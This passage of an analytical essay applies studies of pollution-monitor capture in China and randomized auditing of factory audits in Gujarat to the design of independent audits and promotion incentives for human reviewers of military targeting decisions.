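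The rise in contracts with the assigned monitor depended on career incentives. Chinese city leaders are unlikely to win promotion after the age of 57, so Fisman and colleagues compared leaders who were over 57 at the 2018 National People's Congress, when many promotions took place, with those who were not. Contracts rose by about 25 points under leaders aged 57 or younger. Under older leaders they rose by 3.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison leaves out Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, whose leaders retire later. With those four cities included, contracts also rose under the older leaders, though apparently by less.

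After a city signed its first contract with the firm monitoring its air, the stations reported between 5 and 6 per cent less fine-particle pollution. Satellite estimates for the area within ten kilometres did not change. The reported figures did not move unusually in the months before the contract, which makes it less likely that cities were rewarding firms that had already lowered their readings, or that firms had raised their readings to extort business.

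In cities with such contracts, the quarterly chance of an air pollution penalty for a factory within 15 kilometres of a monitor also fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to factories 30 to 45 kilometres away, partly because the more distant factories received more penalties than before.

Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in the affected cities, but this figure is much less certain than the rise in contracts. Among the more polluted half of cities, satellite readings of fine particles improved by 0.56 micrograms per cubic metre less where the city had hired its monitor. The researchers divided this shortfall by another study's estimate of the benefit of real-time monitoring, 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. That programme began before the stations changed hands, so the result is a rough comparison with the gains from an earlier reform.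 In the less polluted half, they found no significant difference.

Lin Yang, an economist who commented on the paper at a conference, doubted that the contracts proved collusion. A city might hire the firm that runs its monitor because the firm is already there, and perhaps cheaper. In *Discussion of "Strategic Capture of Monitors"*, Yang (2026) also asked why a firm would risk its valuable central contract for a fairly small local one. And if a city moved polluters from the streets around a station to a district seven kilometres away, the air at the station would really improve, but satellite readings averaged over ten kilometres would show no change.

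Fisman and colleagues partly answer the last objection with finer satellite data, which showed no change within five kilometres either. Convenience could explain the contracts, but not why reported pollution then fell. Collusion clearly happened in at least one city, Linfen, where the authorities uncovered tampering with monitors and detained 16 people, including staff of the outside firm. A court sentenced the former head of the environmental bureau to two years in prison. The study is strong evidence that cities tried to win over the firms monitoring them, and reasonable evidence that some of those firms lowered reported pollution in return.

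Yang also points out, in the reform's defence, that a local bureau could once tamper with its stations for free, but afterwards had to award the firm a real contract to get its help. Making cheating more expensive is useful even if some bureaus still do it.

A company that stores hashes for a treaty body might also hope to sell drones or software to the army it helps monitor, and an inspector might want a job at that country's defence ministry. One remedy is to bar auditors from other business with the force during their contract and for some years afterwards. Fisman and colleagues suggest that China could have restricted its monitors this way, but warn that fewer firms might then have bid. An army would have even fewer firms to choose from, because few companies can handle secret targeting data and most of those already work for defence ministries.

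### Paying and checking the auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on those they audit. Since 1996, certain polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Some audits cost less than the necessary measurements, so the auditors had probably skipped some of them.

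Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one, the old system continued. In the other, the researchers made three changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, with a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
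- They had independent experts repeat the measurements after a random 20 per cent of visits.

In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The most accurate third received 52,500 rupees per factory, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported 73 per cent of their readings for airborne particles as just below the legal limit. Independent experts found only 19 per cent in that range, and the experts' readings were generally much higher. In the reformed group, auditors put 39 per cent of readings just below the limit, while the experts found 14 per cent. The gap between auditors and experts therefore fell by more than half, from 54 percentage points to 25.

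The factories responded by polluting less. Average particle levels fell from more than 250 parts per million to less than 200, and one measure of water pollution fell from roughly 300 milligrams per litre to 150. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much of the reduction came from random assignment, central payment or rechecking.

A similar scheme is feasible for engagement logs. Parliament or a treaty body could fund the auditors, assign them to brigades by lot, and have a second team repeat one audit in five. The second team could check exactly how the first counted attacks and approvals and measured review times. To judge the quality of the reviews, it would need other evidence, such as the operator's results on seeded test cases.

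Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal similar to seeding, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a till to see whether the cashier reports it. They considered rechecks more practical because applying this method to pollution would have meant asking factories to pollute more.

Paying auditors for accuracy is consistent with the case against rewarding operators for review times. In Gujarat, the experts measured the same thing as the auditors, and the regulator wanted accuracy from the auditors. A long review time is only a proxy for what an army wants from its operators.

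### Audit scores and promotion

The simplest way to apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result is to keep review times and rejection rates out of promotion decisions. An operator would then have less reason to wait out a timer, and a commander would have less reason to hide a month of bad figures. But people may ignore an audit if a bad result has no consequences.

In another part of the Gujarat experiment, the researchers raised the average number of government inspections at some factories from 1.39 to 3.14 a year. The regulator then cited those factories for more than twice as many violations, but did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, such as closing a factory or cutting off its electricity. Pollution fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, but they think the threat of punishment was still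 too remote to change much.

Someone has to answer for bad results, but an investigation is a better basis for punishment than a score. If a crew's review times are unusually short, an investigator should examine the attacks themselves, since the crew may have had a good reason. If the investigator finds that the crew ignored clear signs of civilians or used a program to keep cases open, that finding should affect their careers.

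Officers would soon learn that low figures lead to investigations, so even this arrangement would give them some reason to game the metrics. Random investigations would reduce the benefit of gaming them. If a brigade neglected its duties in 10 per cent of its attacks, a random sample of 20 attacks would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the neglected ones, even if the brigade's average review time looked good. Investigators would still have to recognise the neglect.

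Based on their model, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks, someone else does the others, and each task has only one person responsible for it. An army could judge the people who propose targets partly on how many useful ones they find, and put reviewers under a different superior who does not reward speed. The strike unit's commander should then have no part in the reviewers' performance reports. Reviewers with no stake in the operation might become too cautious, and soldiers waiting for support could die as a result, so auditors should also test whether reviewers approve valid targets promptly.

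Limits can sometimes replace rewards. A cap on cases per reviewer per hour would restrict what a commander could demand, and an auditor could easily check it from the logs. Commanders would need an emergency exception, and anyone who used it should have to record their name and reason. If a brigade had two reviewers for 1,920 cases in a shift, the officer who set that workload should be held responsible before the reviewers are.
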